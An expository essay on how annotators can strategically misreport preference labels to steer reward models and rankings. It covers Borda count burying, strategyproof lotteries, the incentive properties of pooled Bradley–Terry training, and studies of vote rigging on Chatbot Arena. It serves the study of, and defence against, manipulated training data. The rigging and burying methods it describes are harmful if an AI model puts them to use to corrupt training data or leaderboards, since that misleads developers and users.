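A simple model shows roughly how fast one voter's chance of changing the result falls as the number of voters grows. Suppose there are three candidates and each voter holds one of the six possible rankings at random. Lehtinen calculates that the gap between two candidates' Borda scores has a variance of twice the number of voters. With 201 voters the standard deviation is about 20 points, while one voter who buries a rival shifts the gap by only one point. Her lie can matter only if the gap is a tie or a one-point lead for the rival. The chance of each of these gaps is about 4.5% with 40 voters, 2% with 201 and 0.2% with 20,100,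 so it falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of voters. If the population clearly leans towards one candidate, the chance falls much faster.

By the same arithmetic, an organised group can still change the result. Reversing a 20-point gap among 201 voters takes about 20 people who each shift it by one point, or a tenth of the electorate. With 20,100 voters, the typical gap is about 200 points, so about one voter in a hundred can reverse it.

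The effective size of an annotation pool depends on what the annotator wants to change. The entire pool may supply tens of thousands of labels, but only a few people may label any one prompt, and their labels may have considerable influence on how the reward model ranks responses to similar prompts.

### Honest men and tactical voters

When Jean-Charles de Borda (1733–1799) heard this criticism, he replied, "My scheme is intended only for honest men," according to a 1958 book by Duncan Black that Lehtinen quotes. Singh and de Raaij remark that this condition may have been acceptable for the French Academy of Sciences, where Borda meant his rule to be used. Contractors with no stake in the model may deserve similar trust, but organised groups deserve less.

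*In Praise of Manipulation* (Dowding and van Hees, 2006) argues that people who value democracy shouldn't worry about tactical voting. Dowding and van Hees reject the objection that all tactical voting is insincere. In the 2000 US presidential election, some supporters of Ralph Nader voted for Al Gore because they thought Nader couldn't win. Dowding and van Hees call such votes sincere because these voters did want Gore to win, given the real alternatives. They show that plurality voting, in which each voter names one candidate, allows only this sort of manipulation.

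This defence doesn't cover burying. An annotator who picks the vague answer over the balanced one wants the model to argue for closing the town centre, not to give vague answers, so her label is insincere by Dowding and van Hees's own standard.

They also consider the objection that tactical voting makes decisions hard to understand and favours people with better information. They agree that this can happen, but blame the unequal information. In their view, the chance to vote tactically gives citizens a reason to understand the procedure, learn about one another and take part in politics. A panel with authority over a model's behaviour might benefit in this way if its members could talk to one another and knew how the developer would use their labels. Annotators who work alone don't get this benefit, and the advantage goes to whoever knows most about the training process. If a developer collects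 labels to learn what people think, tactical labels give it false information.

### Strength of feeling

Maskin's case for Borda count in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024) doesn't depend on honesty being the best strategy. Arrow's independence condition requires the order of two candidates to depend only on how people rank those two against each other. Maskin thinks this is too strict because it prevents a voting rule from reflecting how strongly people feel.

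Maskin gives an example in which 45% of voters rank three candidates x, z, y and 55% rank them y, x, z. Borda count puts x first. If the 45% instead rank them x, y, z, Borda count puts y first, although no voter has changed her mind about x and y. Maskin argues that this is reasonable because the expected difference between a voter's utilities for x and y is larger when she places z between them. He proves this assuming that an observer has no prior information that distinguishes the candidates.

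Maskin therefore relaxes Arrow's condition so that the number of candidates a voter places between x and y may also affect their order. He proves that Borda count is the only continuous rule that meets the relaxed condition and several standard requirements, such as treating all voters and all candidates equally. The result also depends on those other requirements. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) studies different rules under the relaxed condition.

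Burying exploits the feature that Maskin defends, which is that ranking more candidates between x and y counts as a stronger preference for one over the other. If the 45% really rank the candidates x, y, z, they can make x win by claiming to rank them x, z, y. Read as Maskin suggests, their ballots would show a strong preference for x over y. In training, the number of responses ranked between A and B also depends on what the base model happened to write, so even an honest ranking is an uncertain guide to how strongly the annotator prefers A to B.

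Maskin acknowledges that voters sometimes have a reason to misrepresent their rankings, but replies that a rule based on reported utilities would be more exposed to manipulation, because voters would gain from exaggerating even with only two candidates. This is a good argument against replacing pairwise labels with numerical ratings. But in lecture slides from 2009, hosted by the Minneapolis Fed, he had listed resistance to manipulation as an important criterion for a voting rule, since otherwise the organisers aren't implementing the rule they intended. Lehtinen argues in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory* that strategic behaviour leads to violations of any condition that could distinguish one rule from another, so rules should be judged by their effects on welfare.

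His 2007 simulations do this for the Borda count, with 201 voters choosing among three candidates in each election. Every voter receives a noisy signal about the candidates' standing and lies only if the expected gain outweighs the risk of a worse result. Someone who likes her second choice almost as much as her first has little to gain from ranking it last, so candidates with strong support lose fewer points to lying. Strategic votes can therefore convey how strongly voters feel, which honest rankings leave out.

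Lehtinen ran 2,000 elections for each set of assumptions. Strategic voters generally elected the candidate with the highest total utility more often than honest voters did, but were less likely to elect a candidate who would beat each of the others in a majority vote. When burying was the only lie available, it raised welfare only if strength of feeling was closely correlated with voters' rankings.

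Part of this also applies to annotators. With β = 1, the lie in the five-annotator example benefited the annotator only if she liked B much more than A, in which case B may have been the better result for the group. With β = 20, the lie benefited her even if she preferred B only slightly, as long as she knew the other labels.

The benefit in Lehtinen's simulations also depends on many people lying in different ways, so that lies against weakly supported candidates outnumber other lies. He found that the benefit remained when all the voters with one of the six rankings stayed honest. He didn't study coalitions or a lone liar among honest voters, and both seem more likely in an annotation pool. His voters' preferences were spread evenly over the six rankings, so no candidate was everyone's third choice. When annotators agree that two answers are good and a third is mediocre, each annotator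 who dishonestly ranks the other good answer last gives the mediocre one an extra point, which is how C could come first with 10 points.

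## When honest labelling is the best strategy under pooled training

Burying a rival works under Borda count because the response with the most points wins, however small its lead. In the five-annotator example, two false labels took A from 13 points to 11, and B won with the 12 it already had. If the developer instead picks each response with probability equal to its share of the points, no annotator can gain by lying.

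### Drawing a response by lot

The proof takes a few lines. The five annotators supply 30 labels, and a response's points are the number of labels it wins, so the lottery amounts to drawing one label at random and using the response it favours. Each label therefore gives 1/30 of the probability to one of two responses, and the annotator who writes it decides which. Nobody else's labels affect that 1/30, and neither do her own labels on other pairs. If she prefers x to y but picks y, her expected utility changes by

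(u(y) − u(x)) / 30

which is negative. She does best by picking the response she prefers on every pair. This holds however strongly she feels, and it also covers labels that go round in a circle.

If everyone is honest, A has a probability of 13/30, B 12/30, C 5/30 and D 0. After the misreport, A has 11/30, B 12/30, C 6/30 and D 1/30. The annotator wanted to help B, but B's probability is unchanged, and she has only moved probability from A, her second choice, to C and D, which she likes less.

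The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only deterministic rules. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studied rules that turn rankings into probabilities. He called such a rule strategyproof if honesty is best whatever utilities lie behind a voter's ranking, and proved that every strategyproof rule is a random mixture of simpler rules, each of which either depends on a single voter's ballot or can choose only between two fixed candidates. Barbera (1979), in *Majority and positional voting in a probabilistic framework*, gave another characterisation of these rules. The Borda lottery fits Gibbard's description. Procaccia (2010), in *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?*, explains that it is the same as drawing one voter at random and then drawing a place on her ballot, with probabilities proportional to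 the points. With four responses, her first choice has a chance of 3/6, her second 2/6 and her third 1/6.

Gibbard thought that all such mixtures were "grossly defective" ways for a community to decide. An obvious defect of the Borda lottery is that a response everyone ranks first gets only 2/m of the probability when there are m responses, which is half with four responses and 2% with a hundred. Procaccia compares rules by the expected Borda score of the response they pick. In the worst case, the lottery guarantees only slightly more than half of the highest score, while choosing a response at random guarantees half. He also proves that with many responses, no strategyproof rule can guarantee much more than half.

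In the five-annotator example, the lottery gives C a probability of one sixth, although every annotator prefers A to C. A strategyproof rule can avoid ever picking a candidate that everybody ranks below the same alternative, but if there are at least three candidates, it must then be a random dictatorship, a result Gibbard credits to Hugo Sonnenschein. Such a rule draws one voter by fixed probabilities and picks her favourite candidate. If every annotator were equally likely to be drawn, it would pick A with probability three fifths and B with probability two fifths.

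Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, pooled training gives every annotator the same welfare as they would get if developers trained language models by drawing labels at random.

### Adding up what a model does to each person

In their framework, a model receives a series of queries, each consisting of a prompt and two possible responses. Each response has a fixed list of numerical features, such as how even-handed and how detailed it is. Let α be the first response's features minus the second's, and let θ be the weights the model puts on the features. The model picks one response at random, choosing the first with Bradley–Terry probability σ(α·θ), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Annotator n has her own weights, θₙ, and the first response is worth α·θₙ more to her than the second.

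Wojtowicz and colleagues measure her welfare relative to a model that tosses a fair coin on every query:

welfare of n = average over queries of (α·θₙ) × (σ(α·θ) − ½)

Her weights are the same for every query, so they can come outside the average:

welfare of n = θₙ·ψ, where ψ = average over queries of α × (σ(α·θ) − ½)

The vector ψ is the model's *impact*. It records how much more of each feature the model delivers than a coin toss would.

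Suppose the two responses to a query differ by one unit of even-handedness in half the queries and by one unit of detail in the rest. A model that picks the more even-handed response 80% of the time and the more detailed one 60% has an impact of (0.15, 0.05). An annotator who puts a weight of 2 on even-handedness and −1 on detail gets a welfare of 2 × 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.25.

Changing θ affects the model's choices in a complicated way, but each annotator's welfare is a weighted sum of the entries of the impact ψ. A coin toss between two models therefore gives each annotator the same expected welfare as one model whose impact is the average of the two. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a model exists or can be approximated as closely as desired. A single model whose random choices have the right averages gives each annotator the same expected welfare as a random dictatorship, so the developer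 doesn't have to train a separate model for each annotator and draw one at random.

### Pooled training as a randomly drawn annotator

When the model's behaviour consists of separate queries, the developer can remove the reason to lie by holding a vote on each. Wojtowicz and colleagues call a rule *voting by issues* if it decides each query using only which side each annotator takes on that query. The rule must follow a unanimous vote, and an annotator who switches sides must never make her new side less likely to win. An annotator's welfare is a sum over queries, and her vote on one query affects only that query's term, so she should vote honestly on all of them. She can't gain by exaggerating, because the strength of her preference doesn't affect the result.

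A majority vote on each query meets this definition. So does picking each side with probability equal to its share of the votes, which gives everyone the same expected welfare as a random dictatorship. Gibbard's results don't rule out the majority vote here because they apply when voters can have any preferences, whereas these annotators' utilities must be linear in the features.

Pooled training uses labels instead of votes, but it can have the same effect. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores make predicted wins equal observed wins, or, when scores depend on features, make them equal after weighting by the features. The average over queries of α times the model's choice probability then equals the average of α times μ, the share of labels that favour the first response. Subtracting half of α from both sides gives

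ψ = average over queries of α × (μ − ½)

This is Proposition 4 in the paper. The right-hand side is also the impact of a simpler procedure, which picks at random one of the annotators who labelled the query and follows her choice. The two procedures can differ on a particular query, but they give each annotator the same total welfare.

If annotators label without noise, so that each always picks the response she prefers, μ is the share of votes. Pooled training then has the same effect as voting by issues, so it is strategyproof (Corollary 1). If each annotator also has the same share of the labels on every query, pooled training is a random dictatorship.

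The Borda lottery is a special case. Give each of the four responses its own feature, and let the deployed model face the six possible pairs equally often. A's predicted wins equal its observed wins, so the model outputs A in 13/30 of all queries. The Bradley–Terry fit then shows what the burying annotator achieves:

| Choice by the deployed model | Probability if everyone is honest | Probability after the misreport |
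|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 43% |
| A over C | 100% | 81% |
| A over D | 100% | 96% |
| B over C | 100% | 85% |
| B over D | 100% | 97% |
| C over D | 100% | 86% |

The lie puts B above A in the scores. B gains 17 percentage points against A but loses 15 against C and 3 against D, so its total is unchanged apart from rounding. A's total falls, and C and D gain what A loses. The annotator is worse off, even though her favourite now ranks first.

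### Conditions for the result

Picking C over A did the annotator no harm under Borda count, because only A or B could win, but here it hurts her because the trained model will have to choose between A and C. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore assume that each query is as common in deployment as in training. If the deployed model only had to choose between A and B, the same lie would raise B's share from 40% to 57% without hurting her. They acknowledge that a developer may not know, even approximately, which queries will come up.

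The model must also choose at random. If it always picked the response with the higher score, the annotator would gain from the lie even with all six pairs equally common. The lie would make B win three pairs instead of two and A win two instead of three, while C would still win one.

Another condition is that annotators' utilities are linear in a fixed set of features. If length is the only feature, for instance, a linear utility can't represent annotators who like medium-length responses least. A developer could add features until a linear utility fits their preferences. But Wojtowicz and colleagues warn that the guarantee is only approximate if the features leave out something people care about, or if training changes the network's internal representation of responses. The guarantee is exact when the developer freezes the representation and trains only the weights on top of it.

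Each annotator's share of the labels must not depend on what they report. A developer who drops annotators after reading their labels gives them a reason to choose labels that will keep them in the pool. Different people may label different queries; training is then no longer a random dictatorship, but it is still strategyproof. The usual penalty on large weights also shifts the impact by an amount proportional to θ.

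### Why noise gives a reason to exaggerate

Bradley–Terry annotators label with noise, so they can gain by exaggerating their preferences. Suppose a hundred annotators have equal shares, and one who would honestly pick *b* over *a* six times in ten picks it every time. This has the same effect on welfare as making the model pick *b* 0.4 percentage points more often. The effect is small, but exaggerating multiplies her influence by five, because her labels go from 10 points above an even split to 50.

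Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every annotator with any share of the labels gains by reporting her true weights multiplied by a number greater than one, instead of reporting them honestly. A larger number is always better, so there is no best report. As the number grows, her result approaches the one she would get by always picking the response she prefers.

If the preferred response is worth u more to her than the other, always picking it gains her

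her share of the labels × u × (1 − σ(u))

on that query. The gain is small when she hardly cares, and also when she cares so much that she already picks her side nearly every time. It is largest when u is about 1.3 and her honest labels favour the better response 78% of the time.

This misreport is much milder than burying, because the annotator still picks the response she prefers. If the other conditions hold, with or without noise, she never gains by picking the one she likes less.

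Whether exaggeration does harm depends on where the noise comes from. If an annotator picks the worse response four times in ten by mistake, exaggeration helps the developer by removing those mistakes. If she splits her choices 60/40 because her preference is weak, the developer loses that information. Once everybody exaggerates, pooled training behaves as it does with noise-free labels, and an annotator with a weak preference has as much influence on a query as one with a strong preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues also bound the difference between noisy pooled training and a random dictatorship. The difference shrinks exponentially as annotators become more decisive, at a rate that depends on the comparison where each annotator is closest to indifferent.

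### How β changes the incentive to lie

Language models choose among far more than two responses, and developers push them towards the ones with the highest scores. In the policy formula from Halpern and colleagues, β measures how hard developers push. (Wojtowicz and colleagues use β for the precision of people's choices.) The formula suggests that annotators do better by manipulating their labels when β is large and by labelling honestly when it is small. The argument below is derived from that formula and isn't a theorem in any of these papers.

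Take m responses that the base model writes equally often, and suppose annotators are almost evenly split on every pair. The scores then lie close together, and for small t the logistic function σ(t) is roughly ½ + t/4. If the scores average zero, the condition that predicted wins equal observed wins becomes

r(a) ≈ (4/m) × (w(a) − (m − 1)/2)

where w(a) adds up the shares of labels that *a* wins against each of its m − 1 opponents. When β is small too, the policy formula gives

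π(a) ≈ (1/m) × (1 + β × r(a))

The probability of each response is now a linear function of its Borda count. Every label moves a fixed amount of probability between two responses, as it does in the lottery, so an annotator can only lose by flipping one. When β = m/(2(m − 1)), which is between ½ and 1, the policy is approximately the Borda lottery. With a smaller β, the policy stays closer to the base model. With a very large β, it picks the Borda winner and burying works again.

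In the five-annotator example, the annotator values B at 1 and both C and D at 0. At β = 1, the lie benefits her only if she values A at less than 0.53. This threshold rises to 0.94 at β = 2, while at β = 0.5 the lie leaves her worse off whatever value she places on A.

The approximation fails when some comparisons are lopsided, as those with C and D are here, so a moderate β doesn't guarantee that honest labelling is the best strategy. The value of β also means little by itself, because doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β. Always choosing the most probable response at deployment would undo the benefit of a small β.

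Whether honest labelling is the best strategy also depends on the base model. Suppose the base model generates C or D only 1% of the time, but annotators still compare all six pairs equally often. Raising the scores of C and D then adds almost nothing to their probability, so an annotator loses little by falsely ranking A below them. Even at β = 0.5, her lie raises B's probability from 45% to 54%, mostly by taking probability from A.

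A very small β removes most of the reason to lie, but only by keeping the policy so near the base model that the labels have little effect. A developer who collects labels to change the model's behaviour therefore can't make β very small.

### What a random dictatorship costs

A random dictatorship gives an annotator the same influence however much is at stake for her. Suppose nine students would each lose one unit of utility if a college-admissions chatbot brought up Pell Grants, and a tenth student, who needs to hear about them, would gain 30. Always mentioning the grants raises average utility by 2.1 units compared with never mentioning them. The random dictatorship mentions them one time in ten, so average utility is lower than if a coin toss decided.

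Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss has no limit in general (Proposition 3). Unless social welfare counts only one person, for any fixed probabilities of being drawn there are preferences for which a random dictatorship achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare. They also prove that the loss is small if everyone's preferences are close to the average.

To see what happens with less extreme preferences, they used four existing collections of human choices. The largest source of judgments about language models was Community Alignment, in which people from five countries compared responses. They kept the 2,387 annotators with at least 20 comparisons each, described the responses by 15 features, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each annotator's choices. The other collections cover kidney allocation, the distribution of donated food, and the trolley problems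 of the Moral Machine experiment, which ask whom a vehicle should spare. For each, they calculated how far a random dictatorship with equal probabilities falls short of the model with the highest social welfare:

| Choices about | Welfare lost | Average majority margin | Accuracy of the fitted preferences on held-out choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Language model responses | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
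| Food distribution | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

The majority margin is the gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a query, so a margin of 0.60 means an 80–20 split. The more people agree, the less welfare the random dictatorship loses. None of the losses is close to the worst case. Wojtowicz and colleagues explain that people in the kidney and food data mostly disagree about how much a feature matters, not whether it is good or bad.

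A loss of 26% is still considerable, but a developer who uses pooled training may already be incurring it, because with noise-free labels and equal shares, pooled training gives everyone the same welfare as the random dictatorship. Some of the Community Alignment annotators did worse than under a coin toss, though this was also true under the model that maximised social welfare. In all four collections, at high choice precision, welfare varied less from person to person under the random dictatorship than under pooled training or the welfare-maximising model.

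These figures depend on comparing the strength of different people's preferences, and the fitted weights are a doubtful measure of strength. An annotator who clicks carelessly gets small weights, just like one who doesn't care, so her welfare counts for less in the total. The trolley figures are the least reliable. In a test on 200 participants, the fitted preferences had an average log loss of 1.005 on held-out choices, worse than the 0.69 from guessing 50% every time, so part of the disagreement in that collection may be estimation error. All four calculations treat the recorded choices as honest, so they measure how much welfare would be lost under a random dictatorship, not how much lying it would prevent.

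## How much a few dishonest or unreliable labels have been found to matter

Most measurements of the effect of bad labels come from public leaderboards that rank chatbots, where the votes are public and the motive to cheat is clear. On the best known, Chatbot Arena (also called LMArena), a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed language models and votes for the better one. The site fits a Bradley–Terry score to each model, where a reward model would score each response. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, note that these rankings affect which models people use, and therefore the developers' publicity, funding and revenue.

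### How few votes decide first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that deleting two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough to change the top-ranked model. In those two votes, the second-ranked model, a version of GPT-4, had lost to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those losses, it overtook another version of GPT-4 and came first.

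Such upsets have a large effect because the labels that most contradict the scores also change them most. The voters may have been honest, although the language model the researchers used as a judge rated both votes as untypical of what users prefer.

Nobody can test every possible set of deletions. Huang and colleagues therefore estimate how much each vote affects the gap between two models, delete the votes with the largest effects and fit the scores again. The second fit confirms each change they report, but their search can miss smaller sets that would also work. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, used a similar method and also tried reversing votes. Both teams counted the changes needed to put a new name in first place:

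| Source of the votes | Total | Deletions, Huang and colleagues | Deletions, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, language models as judges | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-bench, human annotators | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
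| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |

The two teams' counts are identical in two rows but differ tenfold for WebDev Arena. The teams may have treated ties differently, or the second search may have missed a smaller set, so it is safest to read the counts as upper limits.

The basketball results show that this fragility isn't limited to chatbot rankings. MT-bench rankings are much more robust, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the benchmark's 80 carefully designed questions and expert annotators. But MT-bench also compares only six models, and they found that rankings are most fragile where scores are close. The table therefore doesn't show whether MT-bench is more robust because its labels are better or because its models' scores are further apart.

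Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed Chatbot Arena votes and measured the effect on the model ranking with Kendall's τ, which equals 1 when two rankings match. Thirty random changes left τ near 1, while thirty well-chosen reversals lowered it to about 0.985, meaning that about 15 of the 2,016 pairs among the 64 models changed order.

They also set a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model must end up far enough ahead that the two confidence intervals don't overlap. This took about 13 times as many changes on average. For example, swapping 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena in this way meant reversing 12 votes instead of one. Twelve votes are still only 0.02% of the total, but the comparison shows that much of the apparent fragility comes from near-ties. Deleting two votes changes which model ranks first but hardly changes the scores. In a reward model, such a swap would matter only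 under strong optimisation.

### Adding votes to move a model

Someone who wants to rig a leaderboard usually has to add votes of her own, and she can't choose which models the site shows her. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates how many votes she would need by simulating the attack on past Chatbot Arena votes. Moving the second-placed model to first took 696 votes, and moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. Because the favoured model seldom came up, she had to submit about 45,000 prompts in the first case and 206,000 in the second. The simulation assumed that she could recognise the model's answers 95% of the time, an accuracy the researchers had reached for most of the models they tested.

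Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, made rigged votes more effective by having the simulated manipulator use every vote, including those on pairs without the favoured model. They started from about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. Adding 20,000 rigged votes, or about 1.2% of the total, raised a model by roughly ten places on average, compared with four when the manipulator voted only on pairs that included it. Even when the favoured model never came up, it rose five or six places.

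That last result is close to burying, since a model can rise through votes on comparisons that don't include it. The ten-place gain is an upper estimate, because the manipulator knew which models she was comparing. When Min and colleagues hid half of the identities, the gain fell to between four and six places. The models also started at around 92nd place, so the test gives little evidence of how easily a model could reach the top.

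Fleisig and colleagues ran similar simulations with about 100,000 votes on 55 models. With up to 10,000 added votes, the largest rise was 20 places, and 23 models rose by more than ten. Many models could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000 votes. Huang and colleagues cite a case study by Zhao and colleagues, who replaced 10% of votes with random ones and moved two models by up to five places. The designs differ too much for an exact comparison, but the results suggest that purposeful votes shift rankings far more than a similar share of random votes.

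Fleisig and colleagues expected these effects because Siththaranjan and colleagues had shown that Bradley–Terry scores follow Borda count. Their results are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. Leaderboards don't compare all pairs equally often, so their rankings may not match Borda count exactly, and coordinating a tenth of the votes might change the rankings under many other rules too.

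Fleisig and colleagues also simulated manipulations that changed which models or prompts were compared, and found effects of similar size. Together, all the manipulations they simulated could raise a model by up to 45 places. A site can also change the rankings unintentionally by retiring an old model. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from the Chatbot Arena data, along with its 6% of the votes, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places.

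### What the operators did

Both groups that published rigging studies in 2025 had warned Chatbot Arena the year before. The operators worked with the first group on countermeasures, and said in a note to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the rankings. The site already blocked bots, limited how often people could vote and looked for suspicious users, and was adding logins and a test to tell people from programs. The researchers judged that these measures make rigging substantially more expensive.

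The operators knew of no attempts at manipulation, but this is weak evidence of honesty, because a careful manipulator may look like an ordinary voter. Min and colleagues tested a check for users whose votes depart from the normal pattern. Once the simulated manipulator adapted, the check caught her only 20% of the time, and adapting reduced her gain by less than 15%.

They also tried discarding any vote for a model that had less than a 30% chance of winning under the existing scores. This reduced the gain from about ten places to six or seven. But the filter also discards honest upsets, and would probably have removed the two votes that decided first place in the data Huang and colleagues studied. It also protects the current ranking even if that ranking is wrong.

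### Careless users in training data

Vote counts from Chatbot Arena don't show how many bad labels a reward model can tolerate. A leaderboard fits a hundred or so scores to a great many votes, while a reward model has to score answers to thousands of prompts, often with only one or two labels for each. Measuring a reward model's tolerance requires an experiment that trains a language model on labels of known quality.

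Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, tested a way to screen labels from ordinary users. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers to her question and asks which she prefers. She may be the best judge of what she wanted to know, but nobody checks her choice. The developer can't insert test questions either, because users write the prompts.

Cai and Li's solution is to take the two answers from different models, one known to be better. Suppose attentive users pick the better model's answer a share μ of the time. If a user pays attention to a share η of her comparisons and tosses a coin on the rest, she picks it with probability

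½ + η × (μ − ½)

With μ = 0.74, a fully attentive user should pick the better model about 37 times in 50, and a user who pays attention a fifth of the time should pick it about 27 times. An algorithm alternates between estimating how attentiveness varies across all users and estimating each user's own level. The developer then trains only on labels from the users who seem most attentive.

The experiment simulated the users, in most cases 400 of them with 50 comparisons each. A separate reward model stood in for their true preferences. In one version, a fifth of the users were mostly careless and the rest almost always attentive, which makes about 9% of labels wrong. In the other, attentiveness varied smoothly around an average of 75%, which makes about 12.5% wrong. Cai and Li then trained a seven-billion-parameter language model by direct preference optimisation, once on all the labels and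 once on those from the 80% of users ranked most attentive. They measured how often each trained model's answers beat those of the model before training:

| Source of prompts | Wrong labels before filtering | Win rate with all users | Win rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 9% | 63% | 67% |
| UltraFeedback | 12.5% | 58% | 64% |
| HelpSteer3 | 9% | 67% | 73% |
| HelpSteer3 | 12.5% | 67% | 68% |

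Filtering helped every time, even though it left less data, but a one-point gain could be chance. In the second row, selecting users by their actual attentiveness, which is possible only in a simulation, would have raised the win rate to 67%. The method also depends on the gap between the two models. When both answers came from the same model, the filter had no gap to use and the win rate stayed at 59%.

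These users were careless rather than strategic, and the filter would do little against a strategic user. It uses only how often each user picks the better model, not the content of the prompts and answers. With μ = 0.74, an attentive user who answers 45 of her 50 comparisons honestly and reverses her choice on five political ones should still pick the better model about 35 times, close to the 37 expected of an honest user. However, someone who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style would look careless, because the method assumes that all attentive users favour the better model at the same rate.

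### Annotators who contradict themselves

Real careless labelling is less regular than simulated carelessness. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for it in two existing datasets: PRISM, in which people scored chatbots' answers, and PluriHarms, in which they rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. One PRISM annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A PluriHarms annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing.

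In PluriHarms, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of the comparisons between prompts with equivalent meanings. This is a better sign of unreliable rating than the figure for all seven pairs of similar prompts, where the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 36% of comparisons. That figure includes four pairs in which one prompt was more harmful than the other, so an attentive annotator should have rated them differently.

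In PluriHarms, the majority verdict flipped on 18.6% of prompts when the researchers removed highly inconsistent annotators. The verdicts flipped because inconsistent annotators were more lenient, and removing them left a stricter group. Annotators in the more consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher on average. Part of this difference may come from the scale itself, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

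The 18.6% figure measures how sensitive the verdicts are to which annotators are counted. If six of ten annotators call a prompt harmless and three of those six are removed, the verdict becomes harmful by four to three, although nobody has changed her mind or lied. The figure doesn't show that the new verdicts are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this sort of filtering improves a reward model. Their data are ratings rather than pairwise choices, and they accept that choosing between two concrete answers can be easier.

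This filter could backfire against a strategic annotator. An annotator who wants a stricter model and rates every borderline prompt at 100 is perfectly consistent, so the filter would keep her and remove some of the lenient annotators who had been outweighing her.

### The missing evidence on strategic annotators

None of these studies includes a paid annotator who misreported to steer a model. The studies of rigging simulated it, Cai and Li simulated carelessness, and Ghafouri and colleagues found unstable answers from people with no apparent stake in the result.

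The closest thing to a real case involves the owners of models. Fleisig and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues, who argue that private testing before release and uneven sampling have favoured some companies on LMArena. Huang and colleagues say the same work shows that large developers could test several versions and report only the best. LMArena has published a reply, and the extent of the problem is in dispute. If the criticism is right, some owners responded to the incentive by choosing what to enter, not by casting false votes.

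Strategic labelling would be hard to detect even if it were common. An annotator who picks the one-sided answer on every political question might have a strong preference or be exaggerating a mild one. Asking her again wouldn't show which, because a determined liar answers more consistently than an honest person who is unsure. Most preference datasets don't allow that check anyway, because the same person rarely judges the same output twice, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out.

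Burying should leave a clearer trace, because few attentive annotators would sincerely rank a balanced answer below one that is off topic. A tired annotator might do this to any answer, while a strategic one would do it mainly to her favourite's closest rivals.

A developer could look for this by telling a random half of the annotators that their labels will shape a widely used model. Honest annotators might then take more care, which should make such labels rarer. If the labels instead became more common, and fell mostly on strong rivals, that would be good evidence that some annotators were labelling strategically, though it wouldn't identify which ones.

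## What one strategic annotator can do to welfare-maximising training, and the cost of ruling it out

Nobody has yet documented an annotator who lied to steer a language model, so estimates of the harm she could do come from theory. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single liar can ruin the result of a training method designed to produce high social welfare. They also prove that any method that leaves her no reason to lie must lose a great deal of welfare in the worst case.

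### Fitting each annotator separately

In their model, k annotators each label a fixed set of pairs. As in Wojtowicz and colleagues' framework, a response's value to an annotator is a weighted sum of its known features. She lies by labelling as if her weights were different, and she cares only about the final policy's responses.

Pessimistic Social Welfare, proposed by Zhong and colleagues in 2024, estimates each annotator's weights from her own labels, then looks for the policy with the highest average reward across annotators. It is called pessimistic because it uses worst-case estimates where the data leave uncertainty. Kleine Buening and colleagues give it unlimited data, so the pessimism has no effect. The method doesn't pool labels or rank responses by their wins, so any weakness it has is not specific to Borda count.

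Their first example has two annotators and two features. Annotator 1 has weights (1, 0), so she values only the first feature, and annotator 2 has weights (0, 1). Response *a* has features (1/2, 1/2) and response *b* has (3/4, 0). Annotator 1 then reports the weights (1, −1), as if she disliked the second feature, which in fact doesn't matter to her:

| Response | True worth to annotator 1 | True worth to annotator 2 | True total | Total after the lie |
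|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| *b* | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

The method picks *a* if both annotators are honest and *b* if annotator 1 lies. Lying raises her utility from 1/2 to 3/4 but lowers annotator 2's from 1/2 to zero, so the total falls from 1 to 3/4.

Burying a rival takes at least three responses, but this lie works with two because the method adds up strengths of preference. Annotator 1 would honestly pick *b* over *a* in 56% of comparisons, and the lie raises this to 68%. She is exaggerating a preference she has, so the developer couldn't detect the lie from her labels on this pair. Annotator 2 can exaggerate too. If she reports (−1, 1), the two responses tie at zero, and the developer can no longer tell from the reports which has the higher true total.

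### Weight on a feature nobody cares about

The loss in that example is a quarter of the total. Proposition 3.4 shows that the loss can be almost all of the total, even if only one of the k annotators lies. The construction uses a third feature, to which every annotator is indifferent.

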